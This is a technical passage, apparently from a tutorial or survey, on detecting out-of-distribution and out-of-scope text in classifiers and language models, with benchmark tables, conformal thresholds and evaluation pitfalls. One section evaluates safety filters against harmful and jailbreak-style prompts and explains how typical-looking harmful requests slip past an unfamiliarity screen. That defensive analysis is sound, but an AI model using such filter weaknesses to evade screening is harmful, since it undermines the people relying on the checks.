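One option is to replace the model's output layer, which gives a logit to every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that gives one logit to each label. The new layer usually takes the last token's representation as input, because only that representation can depend on the whole text. Confidence is then computed as it is in BERT, and all the causes of overconfidence described earlier still apply.

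Another option keeps the original output layer and treats the label as the next words to write. If a label's name consists of the tokens a₁ to a_L, its probability given the text x is

p(label | x) = p(a₁ | x) · p(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · p(a_L | x, a₁, …, a_{L−1}).

Liu, Zhan and colleagues simplify this by using only the first token of each name, after renaming any labels that begin with the same token.

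A large language model's softmax covers its whole vocabulary, so the labels don't have to share all the probability. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.06 and "negative" 0.02, with the other 0.92 spread over unrelated words. The low 0.06 is a useful warning that the text may be unfamiliar. If a program rescales the two label probabilities to add up to 1, confidence becomes 0.75 and the warning disappears. Fine-tuning can also remove the warning. Every training text is followed by one of the labels, so minimizing cross-entropy trains the model to put nearly all its probability on label words, and doesn't discourage this on unfamiliar text.

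The third option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and list the labels in a prompt along with "none of these", which serves as a reject class without training examples. Two causes of overconfidence should be weaker here, because no training on the task has enlarged the logits or taught the model to ignore features that don't separate the labels. However, the answer depends on how the model interprets the label names. The label *transfer*, for example, doesn't specify whether the bank handles transfers abroad. The prompt also usually omits how common out-of-scope requests are, which affects when the model should reject a request. Neither Liu, Zhan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues, whose results appear below, tested this option.

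A written answer also discards information. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard, a language model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. On six sets of toxic text, AUROC ranged from 57% to 75% when the score was only the word the model wrote, and from 74% to 90% when the score was the probability of "safe" divided by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". A written "none of these" has the same limitation, because it gives every request one of two scores and leaves no threshold to adjust.

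### Label-word confidence before and after fine-tuning

Liu, Zhan and colleagues measured label-word confidence in LLaMA before and after fine-tuning. The unfamiliar text came from other datasets for SST-2 and newsgroups, and from the half of the intents left out of training for the two CLINC domains. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Familiar data | 7B original, softmax | 65B original, softmax | 7B fine-tuned, softmax | 7B fine-tuned, energy | 7B fine-tuned, cosine |
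|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| Newsgroups | 44.1 | 61.6 | 95.9 | 96.8 | 99.3 |
| CLINC banking | 72.0 | 82.3 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 96.4 |
| CLINC travel | 58.4 | 73.9 | 94.2 | 94.8 | 97.8 |

The original models did poorly partly because their input didn't list the labels. It contained only the text and a marker for where the output should start, which did little to make a label a likely output. A model with the labels listed in its prompt might do much better.

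Fine-tuning made softmax confidence useful on all four datasets. Energy scored within 1.5 points of softmax confidence, while cosine distance was consistently better. On the banking intents, FPR95 was 26.9% for softmax confidence and 14.7% for cosine distance. Training for too long could reverse some of the gains, especially for scores based on logits. Adding a classification layer harmed softmax confidence and energy too, as described earlier for distance scores.

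Cosine distance works with very few training examples. With one example per intent, it had an AUROC of 90.5% on banking and 91.0% on travel, compared with 84.6% and 76.7% for softmax confidence. Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 50%, because one example per class gives no information about how a class varies. With five examples per intent, cosine distance reached 96.2% and 97.4%.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute this success to LLaMA's more spread-out representations. The average cosine similarity between the representations of two CLINC requests was 0.47 in LLaMA-7B but 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, where all the representations point in nearly the same direction. This can't be the whole explanation. Cosine distance in the original RoBERTa-large still separated newsgroup posts from other datasets with an AUROC of 99.8%, so tiny differences in direction can be enough if they are consistent.

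On the harder banking test, the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 67.0% with softmax confidence, almost 27 points below LLaMA. When *bank balance* was a known intent and *bill balance* was not, RoBERTa usually labelled requests like "what are my bills this month" as *bank balance*. LLaMA mostly avoided this mistake, but made it on "what is the balance on my bills". The two models differ in size, training data and how they produce labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

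Compressing a model can also weaken detection. Storing the original LLaMA-7B's weights as 8-bit integers lowered the AUROC on SST-2 from 99.0% to 96.0% for cosine distance and from 90.5% to 87.4% for softmax confidence.

### Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original

A language model can also score the input text itself. Let p_in(x) be the probability of a text x among familiar texts and p_out(x) its probability among unfamiliar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no score catches more unfamiliar texts for a given rate of false alarms than the ratio

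S(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x).

A model fine-tuned on familiar texts can estimate p_in, but p_out is unknown. Ranking texts by p_in alone amounts to assuming that p_out is constant, as if unfamiliar texts were random strings of characters. Real unfamiliar texts are usually ordinary language, so Zhang and colleagues use the original model, before fine-tuning, as a stand-in for p_out. Taking logarithms turns the score into a sum over tokens:

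ln S(x) = Σ_t ln [p_original(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) / p_fine-tuned(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})].

Each term compares the two models on the same token. A rare surname lowers both probabilities, so most of its effect cancels. Much of the effect of length also cancels, because an extra token can move the ratio in either direction. In this invented example, each model assigns the same probability to every token in a request.

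| Request | Tokens | Probability per token, original | Probability per token, fine-tuned | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −16.1 | −13.9 |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −12.9 | 0.9 |

Raw likelihood ranks the unfamiliar request as more familiar because it is shorter. The ratio ranks the two correctly. Perplexity would too, but it doesn't correct for words that are hard to predict in any context.

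Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on user requests, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and no intent labels. On the same data splits, they also ran Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which uses Mahalanobis distance in a classifier fine-tuned on intent labels. The last column gives the results for that method.

| Dataset | Raw likelihood, AUROC (%) | Ratio, AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis with labels, AUROC (%) |
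|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC | 82.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

The ratio scored higher than raw likelihood on all three datasets but well below Mahalanobis distance on CLINC. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more on CLINC because it has 150 known intents, compared with 5 in their version of SNIPS. A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 91.5%, still below Mahalanobis distance on CLINC.

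The method needs probabilities from both models, which roughly doubles the computation. With LoRA, one copy of the weights is enough, because switching off the added matrices recovers the original model. The derivation also requires a model fine-tuned to predict the texts themselves. Liu, Zhan and colleagues trained theirs to predict only the labels, so its probabilities for the input would be a poor estimate of p_in.

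#### Scoring the answer as well as the question

Short questions contain little text from which to compute the ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, using a set of maths problems as the familiar data. When computed from the question alone, the ratio had an AUROC of 21.4% for separating these problems from questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, so it usually ranked the SQuAD questions as more familiar.

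The model then answered each question, and its answer was scored too. Asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath did unnecessary arithmetic with the number of states and answered 30. The ratio for the answer *given* the question reached 73.9% on SQuAD. With a model fine-tuned on legal text, the same score fell to 39.2%, but the ratio for the answer alone reached 90.8%. Across these two models and three sets of unfamiliar questions, only the answer-only ratio always beat chance, although it wasn't always the best. Using it also requires generating an answer before deciding whether to reject the question.

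### Scores that rank unfamiliar text the wrong way round

Saghir studied cases in which a detector ranks unfamiliar texts as more familiar than familiar ones. The detector used nine features that describe how a text's representation changes from layer to layer in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and measured each text's Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of familiar texts. The tests compared texts of similar length.

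The reversal on hateful tweets also appeared in two other tests. The distance score had an AUROC of 46.7% on toxic comments from news sites and 43.5% on ironic tweets, with non-ironic tweets as the familiar data. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 61.4% on the irony test using the same features, so the features did distinguish the two groups.

Saghir tested whether the tighter clustering of the unfamiliar texts caused the reversals by spreading their features out around the same centre until they varied as much as those of the familiar texts. AUROC rose from 44.4% to 54.5% on hateful tweets and from 45.7% to 57.2% on toxic chatbot conversations. On spam, the unfamiliar texts were already more spread out than the familiar ones, so matching the spread meant pulling the unfamiliar texts closer together, and AUROC fell from 74.2% to 63.6%. Spread therefore affects detection,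 but the adjustment can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar.

Other scores reverse from one dataset to another. The table gives AUROC in per cent on length-matched development data. Energy here comes from the vocabulary logits, averaged over the input tokens.

| Unfamiliar text | Energy | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours | Layer-change distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
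| Toxic chatbot conversations | 60.7 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| Hateful tweets | 52.0 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 39.8 |
| Prompts written to bypass safety training | 77.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 84.7 |
| Spam text messages | 33.8 | 29.8 | 92.5 | 86.7 |
| Sports news (world news is familiar) | 65.8 | 53.9 | 92.4 | 75.1 |

The energy score ranked toxic conversations correctly but spam in reverse, while the nearest-neighbour score did the opposite. A developer without labelled examples of the unfamiliar text could not know which score to reverse.

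On a collection of text messages, Zhang and colleagues found that raw likelihood detected spam with an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 86.6% for their ratio. Message length may explain this better than their suggestion that deliberate misspellings make spam unlike ordinary language. In Saghir's sample from the same kind of data, spam messages had on average 2.3 times as many tokens as normal ones, which lowers their raw likelihood. At similar lengths, perplexity had an AUROC of only 29.8%, so spam was usually more predictable per token. On the Enron email collection, the ratio did far better than raw likelihood, at 99.1% compared with 72.1%.

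### Keeping information from individual tokens

Many distance scores first average a text's token representations, which can hide what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them.

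AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. For a learned direction w and token representations z₁ to z_T, it computes

pooled(w) = Σ_t a_t (w · z_t), where a_t = exp(β w · z_t) / Σ_s exp(β w · z_s).

Tokens whose vectors point along a direction w get more weight, by an amount that β controls. For each of many such directions, the method takes the squared difference between a text's pooled value and the value pooled over all familiar tokens, and the OOD score is the sum of these squared differences. Training chooses directions that keep the pooled values of familiar texts close to the value for all familiar tokens, with a penalty that stops the direction vectors from shrinking to zero. If β is zero, all tokens count equally and the method can reproduce Mahalanobis distance on the average token vector.

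In the two-token example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. For a familiar text, w · z is 2 for one token and −2 for the other. The tokens' weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled value is 1.93. For an unfamiliar text, w · z is 0 for both tokens, so the pooled value is 0. The squared difference between the pooled values is about 3.7, whereas the plain averages of the two texts were the same.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on models that write summaries or translations, without using any unfamiliar text in training. The table gives the method's average FPR95, in per cent, when it uses representations of the input.

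| Task | Mahalanobis on the average | Nearest neighbours | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 39.7 | 60.6 | 4.7 |
| Translating English to French | 80.5 | 80.3 | 75.3 |

For summarization, AP-OOD reduced FPR95 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* to 12.9%, from 92.2% with Mahalanobis distance. Detection improved only slightly for translation, so averaging was not the main obstacle there. The test closest to ordinary classification used sound recordings of machines, where FPR95 was 22.4% with AP-OOD and 36.4% with softmax confidence. These results make AP-OOD worth trying on a text classifier, but they don't show how well it would detect short out-of-scope requests.

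### What counts as unfamiliar to a pretrained model

A model trained on much of the public web has probably seen film reviews, bank queries and hate speech, so little ordinary text is new to it. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, states that the usual notion of distribution shift applies less to them because task boundaries are unclear. Hofmann and colleagues add that developers often keep training data private, and that training in several stages makes it ambiguous which distribution should count as familiar. Public test sets may also be in the pretraining data.

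Saghir avoids the problem by defining unfamiliar text as text that differs from a reference set chosen for the application, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. This works for a fine-tuned classifier because its fine-tuning texts can serve as the reference. Zhang and colleagues' ratio applies the same idea by measuring whether a text fits the fine-tuning data better than it fits language in general.

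For a prompted model, a list of labels may be the only reference for what counts as familiar. That list is enough to define a semantic shift, because a person can judge whether a request fits any label. Defining a background shift, such as a change to slang, also requires a sample of normal requests to establish the usual style. Collecting a few hundred real requests would therefore help, even if nobody plans to train on them. Hallucination detection is a separate task, because a model can give false answers to familiar questions.

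### Screening harmful prompts as unfamiliar ones

Ganguly and colleagues built a safety filter, T3, that learns what safe prompts look like and flags prompts that differ from them, so it needs no harmful examples. Three embedding models convert each prompt into vectors. For each model, T3 computes four measures of how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of safe prompts. It then models the twelve values using safe data. The reference set contained about 40,000 prompts, mostly instructions and questions for AI assistants.

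The table shows the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine. False alarms are the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, which is the reverse definition of FPR95 mentioned earlier.

| Harmful text | AUROC (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive social media posts | 99.4 | 2.0 |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 96.8 | 17.2 |
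| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 95.8 | 17.3 |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 60.8 | 87.6 |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 58.0 | 87.6 |

The pattern suggests that T3 partly detects a change of source. It caught social media posts almost perfectly, but these look unlike instructions to an assistant whether or not they are offensive. It did little better than guessing on harmful questions, which resemble ordinary ones. A harmless tweet might therefore trigger the filter too.

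Two of the four measures also use a prompt's distance from its neighbours in the test batch, so their values depend on the other prompts in it. In a separate comparison that used only the other two measures, false alarms rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. Performance could therefore change when harmful prompts arrive one at a time among many safe ones.

Existing scores did worse in these tests. Energy had an AUROC between 45.8% and 59.0% on twelve sets of harmful text, with a false alarm rate of at least 92%. These results are weak evidence about how well energy works in a classifier trained for a real task, because energy depends on the classifier's logits and these tests applied it to general-purpose embeddings. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 27.2% on AdvBench and 22.9% on XSTest, so it usually ranked harmful requests as more typical than safe ones.

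Harmful and unfamiliar are different properties. A request for help with an obscure dialect may be unfamiliar but harmless, and a plainly worded request for help with a crime may look like an ordinary question. Ganguly and colleagues tested an extreme case, using pairs of responses in which human raters had preferred one and rejected the other. The two were often nearly identical, and the supposedly safe set itself contained a lot of profanity. No method did significantly better than chance. They recommend using unfamiliarity as a first screen, since it takes little compute, and passing borderline cases to a system that can reason about the user's intent. However, a harmful request that looks entirely typical would pass the first screen and never reach that system, so a filter for harm also needs to check what the user is asking for.

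## Choosing a score, setting a threshold and checking it in use

A team that wants to use a detector has to choose a score, set a threshold and decide what happens to the text that the threshold rejects. The right score depends on which kind of unfamiliar text would cause harm. A bank's assistant needs to detect requests that fit none of its intents. A review classifier that moves to a new source may only need to know whether its labels are still accurate. The following order works for both:

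1. Collect examples of the unfamiliar text that matters, and check whether any known label would be right for them.
2. Pick a score that suits this kind of shift and uses only what the team can access or change.
3. Set the threshold using familiar texts that played no part in training.
4. Test on several sets of unfamiliar text that nobody used to choose the score, its settings or the threshold. At least one set should closely resemble the familiar text.
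5. Decide what the system does with a rejected message.

| Situation | Score to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is to catch wrong labels | Softmax confidence | Misses confident mistakes |
| Only the logits are available | Softmax confidence, plus energy if there are three or more labels | Misses differences that the final layer ignores |
| New classes are likely | Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance in the fine-tuned model | Misses classes close to the known ones |
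| A new source is likely | The same distances in the original pretrained model | Often misses new classes |
| Either shift is possible | GNOME, which averages the distances from both models | Runs two models on every text |
| Retraining is possible and real out-of-scope examples exist | A reject class or outlier exposure | May miss text unlike the examples |

### Setting the threshold on familiar text

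Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out data to limit how often a system makes a chosen kind of error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version for detecting outliers. It sorts the OOD scores of n held-out familiar texts from lowest to highest and uses the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the largest acceptable false alarm rate on familiar text and the brackets mean rounding up. The system flags any text with a higher score. With 1,000 texts and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st score.

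If a new message comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 texts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the combined ranking. The system flags the message only if it ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of 50/1,001, or just under 5%, for any classifier and any score.

The 5% limit applies to the false alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. The rate for any one set varies around that average, following a known distribution. With 1,000 texts, the rate falls between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With 100 texts, the range is 1.6% to 9.9%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 texts for most purposes.

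The method doesn't guarantee any detection rate for unfamiliar text, because it uses none. A detector that gave every message a random score would also meet the 5% limit, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar messages. In one example, Angelopoulos and Bates limited false alarms on non-toxic Wikipedia comments to 10% and caught 70% of the toxic ones. The method guarantees the 10% limit, but the 70% depends on the score, and they could measure it only because they had labelled toxic comments.

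### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 (2%) are out-of-distribution, and its threshold accepts 95% of familiar text. It then flags 490 of the 9,800 familiar messages. With an FPR95 of 35%, the average Zhou and colleagues measured for softmax confidence, it misses 70 of the 200 unfamiliar messages and flags the other 130. Only 130 of the 620 flagged messages, or 21%, are out-of-distribution.

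Their best method uses a much better score, with an FPR95 of 1.7%. It would catch about 197 of the unfamiliar messages, but only 29% of its alarms would be right, because the threshold still produces the same 490 false alarms. Even a perfect ranking would give 200 correct alarms out of 690 at that threshold, which is also 29%.

In general, if π is the share of messages that are unfamiliar, r the share of those that the detector catches and a the false alarm rate on familiar text, then

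precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)a].

When π = 0.02, a can be no more than about 2% if at least half the alarms are to be right, so the threshold must accept at least 98% of familiar text. Flagging less text also means missing more unfamiliar messages, but the better score misses fewer of them. FPR95 alone doesn't determine how many each score would miss, so the table assumes that familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of equal width.

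| Familiar text accepted | False alarms | Caught, FPR95 of 35% | Alarms that are right | Caught, FPR95 of 1.7% | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 490 | 130 | 21% | 197 | 29% |
| 99% | 98 | 77 | 44% | 185 | 65% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 29 | 75% | 150 | 94% |

Moving the threshold from 95% to 99% costs the better score 12 catches and the weaker one 53.

A team can also directly limit the share of flagged messages that are false alarms. For each message, it computes a p-value, (1 + c)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration texts and c is the number of those that score at least as high as the message. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that these p-values can limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged messages in a batch. With a 20% limit, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag 200 of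 10,000 messages only if all 200 had p-values of 0.004 or less. As before, the limit applies to the average over calibration sets.

### A separate threshold for each class

A single threshold can produce most of its false alarms in one class. If customers ask for their balance in a few standard phrases but describe lost cards in many different ways, the lost-card requests will tend to lie farther from their class centre, and the system will reject more of them. One remedy is to apply the conformal rule to each class separately and reject a text only if its score for every class exceeds that class's threshold. Each class then needs enough validation data. CLINC150 has 20 validation queries per intent, so a 5% limit on false alarms puts each threshold at the highest of the 20 scores. With fewer than 19 queries per class, the only way to guarantee the limit is to accept everything.

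Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, learn the thresholds instead. They fine-tune BERT on the known intents, find the centre of each class and draw a ball around it. A request outside every ball counts as unknown, and any other request gets the label of the nearest centre. Training minimises the average of |d_i − Δ|, where d_i is the distance from training text i to the centre of its class and Δ is the radius of that class's ball. Texts outside their class's ball increase its radius, and texts inside reduce it.

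This average is lowest when Δ is the median distance. For distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best radius is 3, which leaves two of the five texts outside. In a large class, the best radius would exclude about half of the training texts. The radii in the experiments must have been larger, because the method reached an F1 score of 88.6% on known intents when trained on three-quarters of CLINC150's intents. Anyone using the method should check how much familiar text falls outside each ball.

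In the same test, F1 on unknown requests was 83.9%, compared with 59.1% for softmax confidence. On banking requests, it was 66.5% compared with 39.2%. These are averages over ten runs. The softmax baseline used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the gap reflects both a better score and a better threshold. Setting both methods to accept the same share of held-out familiar text would separate the two effects. Zhang, Xu and Lin also found that making the learned balls larger or smaller worsened the results.

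### Automatic tuning

*AutoIntent*, a software package by Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues (2025), automates much of this work. It chooses an embedding model, then a classifier and finally a decision rule. Because the decision rule is separate from the classifier, a team can try many thresholds without recomputing scores. One option searches for a threshold that balances accuracy on in-scope and out-of-scope text, and another for the threshold with the highest F1 score.

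On CLINC150, AutoIntent reached 96.1% accuracy on in-scope requests and an F1 score of 76.8% on out-of-scope ones. AutoGluon, a general-purpose package with no built-in out-of-scope detection, was almost as accurate on in-scope requests, at 95.8%, but its out-of-scope F1 was 48.5%. Alekseev and colleagues had given it an extra class for out-of-scope requests. The result supports tuning a threshold, but it doesn't show that AutoIntent's classifier ranks unfamiliar text better. A threshold that maximises F1 depends on the share of out-of-scope text in the tuning data. If that share is much higher than in real traffic, the system will reject too many messages.

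### What to do with rejected messages

A false alarm does little harm if the assistant asks "Did you mean your balance?" but much more if it transfers the user to a member of staff. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst et al., 2024) uses conformal prediction to choose between responses. For each message, the method computes a set of intents that contains the right one for a chosen share of messages, such as 97%. If the set has one intent, the assistant acts on it. If it has two to seven, the assistant asks the user to choose. If it has more than seven, the assistant asks the user to rephrase or passes the conversation to a person.

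On a public set of banking requests, 73% of messages produced a single intent and 4% were too ambiguous for a question. On real Dutch banking data, only 25% produced a single intent and 11% were too ambiguous, even though the target rate was lower, at 90%.

The sets carry no guarantee for out-of-scope requests, because no intent is correct for them. With settings chosen for in-scope requests, the method's F1 for detecting out-of-scope requests on CLINC150 was 0.07. Its AUROC was 88%, so it ranked requests well but the cutoff was in the wrong place. When den Hengst and colleagues chose the settings using out-of-scope examples, F1 rose to 0.91. Those settings would also make the assistant ask more questions, with more options in each.

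The default threshold also matters, because many people never change it. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector in IBM's commercial assistant platform, which rejects a message if its adjusted confidence is below 0.2. The paper reports that only a small fraction of chatbot designers try to tune this threshold.

### Predicting which decisions are wrong

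Even with a good threshold, a system can accept an unfamiliar text, reject a familiar one or give a familiar text the wrong label. In *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) tested whether an uncertainty score could identify all three kinds of error, so that a person could review the doubtful decisions.

Erlygin and Zaytsev's method, HolUE, combines a measure of how clearly a text belongs to one known class with an estimate of how ambiguous the text itself is. A small network, trained on the system's validation errors, turns the two into a single score. To evaluate HolUE, they removed the most uncertain half of the decisions step by step and measured how quickly F1 improved. The resulting prediction rejection ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering of errors, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

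The table compares HolUE with the ambiguity measure alone (SCF) and with a simple baseline that uses the distance between a text's score and the threshold. Each percentage in the headings is the share of unfamiliar text that the system accepts.

| Dataset | Distance, 10% | SCF, 10% | HolUE, 10% | Distance, 50% | SCF, 50% | HolUE, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
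| AG News | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| DBPedia | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Authorship (PAN) | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| CLINC150 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

HolUE helped most when the threshold was strict enough to accept little unfamiliar text. Such a threshold also rejects more familiar text, and the score of a wrongly rejected text can be far from the threshold, where the simple baseline rates the decision as safe.

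Erlygin and Zaytsev report improvements of 40% to 365% over SCF, but SCF was often the weaker baseline. On CLINC150 at the looser threshold, HolUE scored 0.60 and the simple distance scored 0.59. The three topic datasets (the first three rows) are also easier than ordinary message classification because the system judged texts in groups of five. The study supports reviewing uncertain rejections as well as uncertain acceptances, but the simple distance may be enough for an intent classifier with a loose threshold.

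### How test results mislead

**Tuning on the test outliers.** A detector can look far better than it is if the test outliers resemble the ones used to build it. In tests by Qian and colleagues, a classifier with an extra class for out-of-scope requests caught 92.8% of those like its training examples but only 32.7% of those from other domains. Threshold tuning can cause a milder version of the same problem if the tuning and test outliers come from the same collection, as in the CLINC150 tests by Larson and colleagues. Papers can also be unclear about whether outliers were used for tuning. *DROID* states that its threshold uses only in-domain data, but its threshold of 0.7 is the one that best separated known from unknown text in a validation set that includes 221 unrelated questions. Resetting the threshold on in-domain text alone shows how much a result depended on the tuning outliers.

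**Text length.** If a detector mostly responds to length, its AUROC falls sharply when the familiar and unfamiliar texts have similar lengths. False alarm rates may also differ between short and long messages. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), which studied the detection of AI-written text, found that a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate at length 200 gave a rate of 1.0% at length 10. Separate conformal thresholds for short, medium and long messages would correct the false alarm rates but would not improve a weak score. Another way to check whether a detector relies on length is to rank texts by length alone. *Wat zei je?* (2020) did this for machine translation and found that rejecting sentences by length worked worse than rejecting them at random, so length could not explain its detector's success.

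A good average that includes easy datasets can hide poor results on the data that most resembles real use. Qian and colleagues report an average AUROC of 92.6% and an average FPR95 of 27.2% across all their test sets. On three small, unbalanced datasets meant to resemble real chatbots, AUROC was 82.8% and FPR95 was 71.0%. Reporting each pair of datasets separately makes such gaps visible.

A ranking of detectors from a single random seed may be partly luck, because retraining can change which method comes first. Podolskiy and colleagues' results on SNIPS differed widely between runs. A finite test set adds more noise. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) corrected the AUROC of image detectors so that it would be unlikely to overstate performance. The correction usually lowered it by one to two points, so a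 lead of half a point is weak evidence that one detector is better.

### When familiar text changes

A threshold can also become outdated because familiar text drifts. For example, customers may pick up new slang, or ask about a new product in requests that still fit the old intents. The usual sign is a rising alarm rate, but an increase in out-of-distribution messages can also cause this. In the earlier example, the better score flags 6.9% of messages. If drift doubled the false alarm rate on familiar text to 10%, the system would flag 11.8%. It would flag the same share without drift if the proportion of out-of-distribution messages rose from 2% to 7.3%. Checking a random sample of flagged messages would distinguish the two causes, because about 17% of flagged messages would be out-of-distribution in the first case and 61% in the second.

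Missed messages are harder to find. In the original example, the weaker score leaves 70 unfamiliar messages among the 9,380 accepted, so a reviewer who read 500 accepted messages at random would find about four unfamiliar ones.

Updating the threshold regularly can restore the intended false alarm rate. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using only a recent window of data or giving older examples less weight. If each text counts 1% less than the one after it, the calibration set is equivalent to at most about 199 equally weighted texts, however many the team has stored, so the threshold becomes less stable.

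Someone must still check that the calibration texts are familiar. If 7% of an unchecked window is unfamiliar, a threshold that accepts 95% of the window rejects only 5%, so it must accept at least two-sevenths of the unfamiliar messages. A new detector also needs checking on live traffic before it takes over. Qian and colleagues ran theirs on a random 10% of real messages for months before users saw its decisions.

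Recalibration corrects only the alarm rate. If the classifier has become less accurate on the new wording, a higher threshold will let more of its mistakes through, so the team should measure accuracy on a labelled sample of recent messages before changing it.
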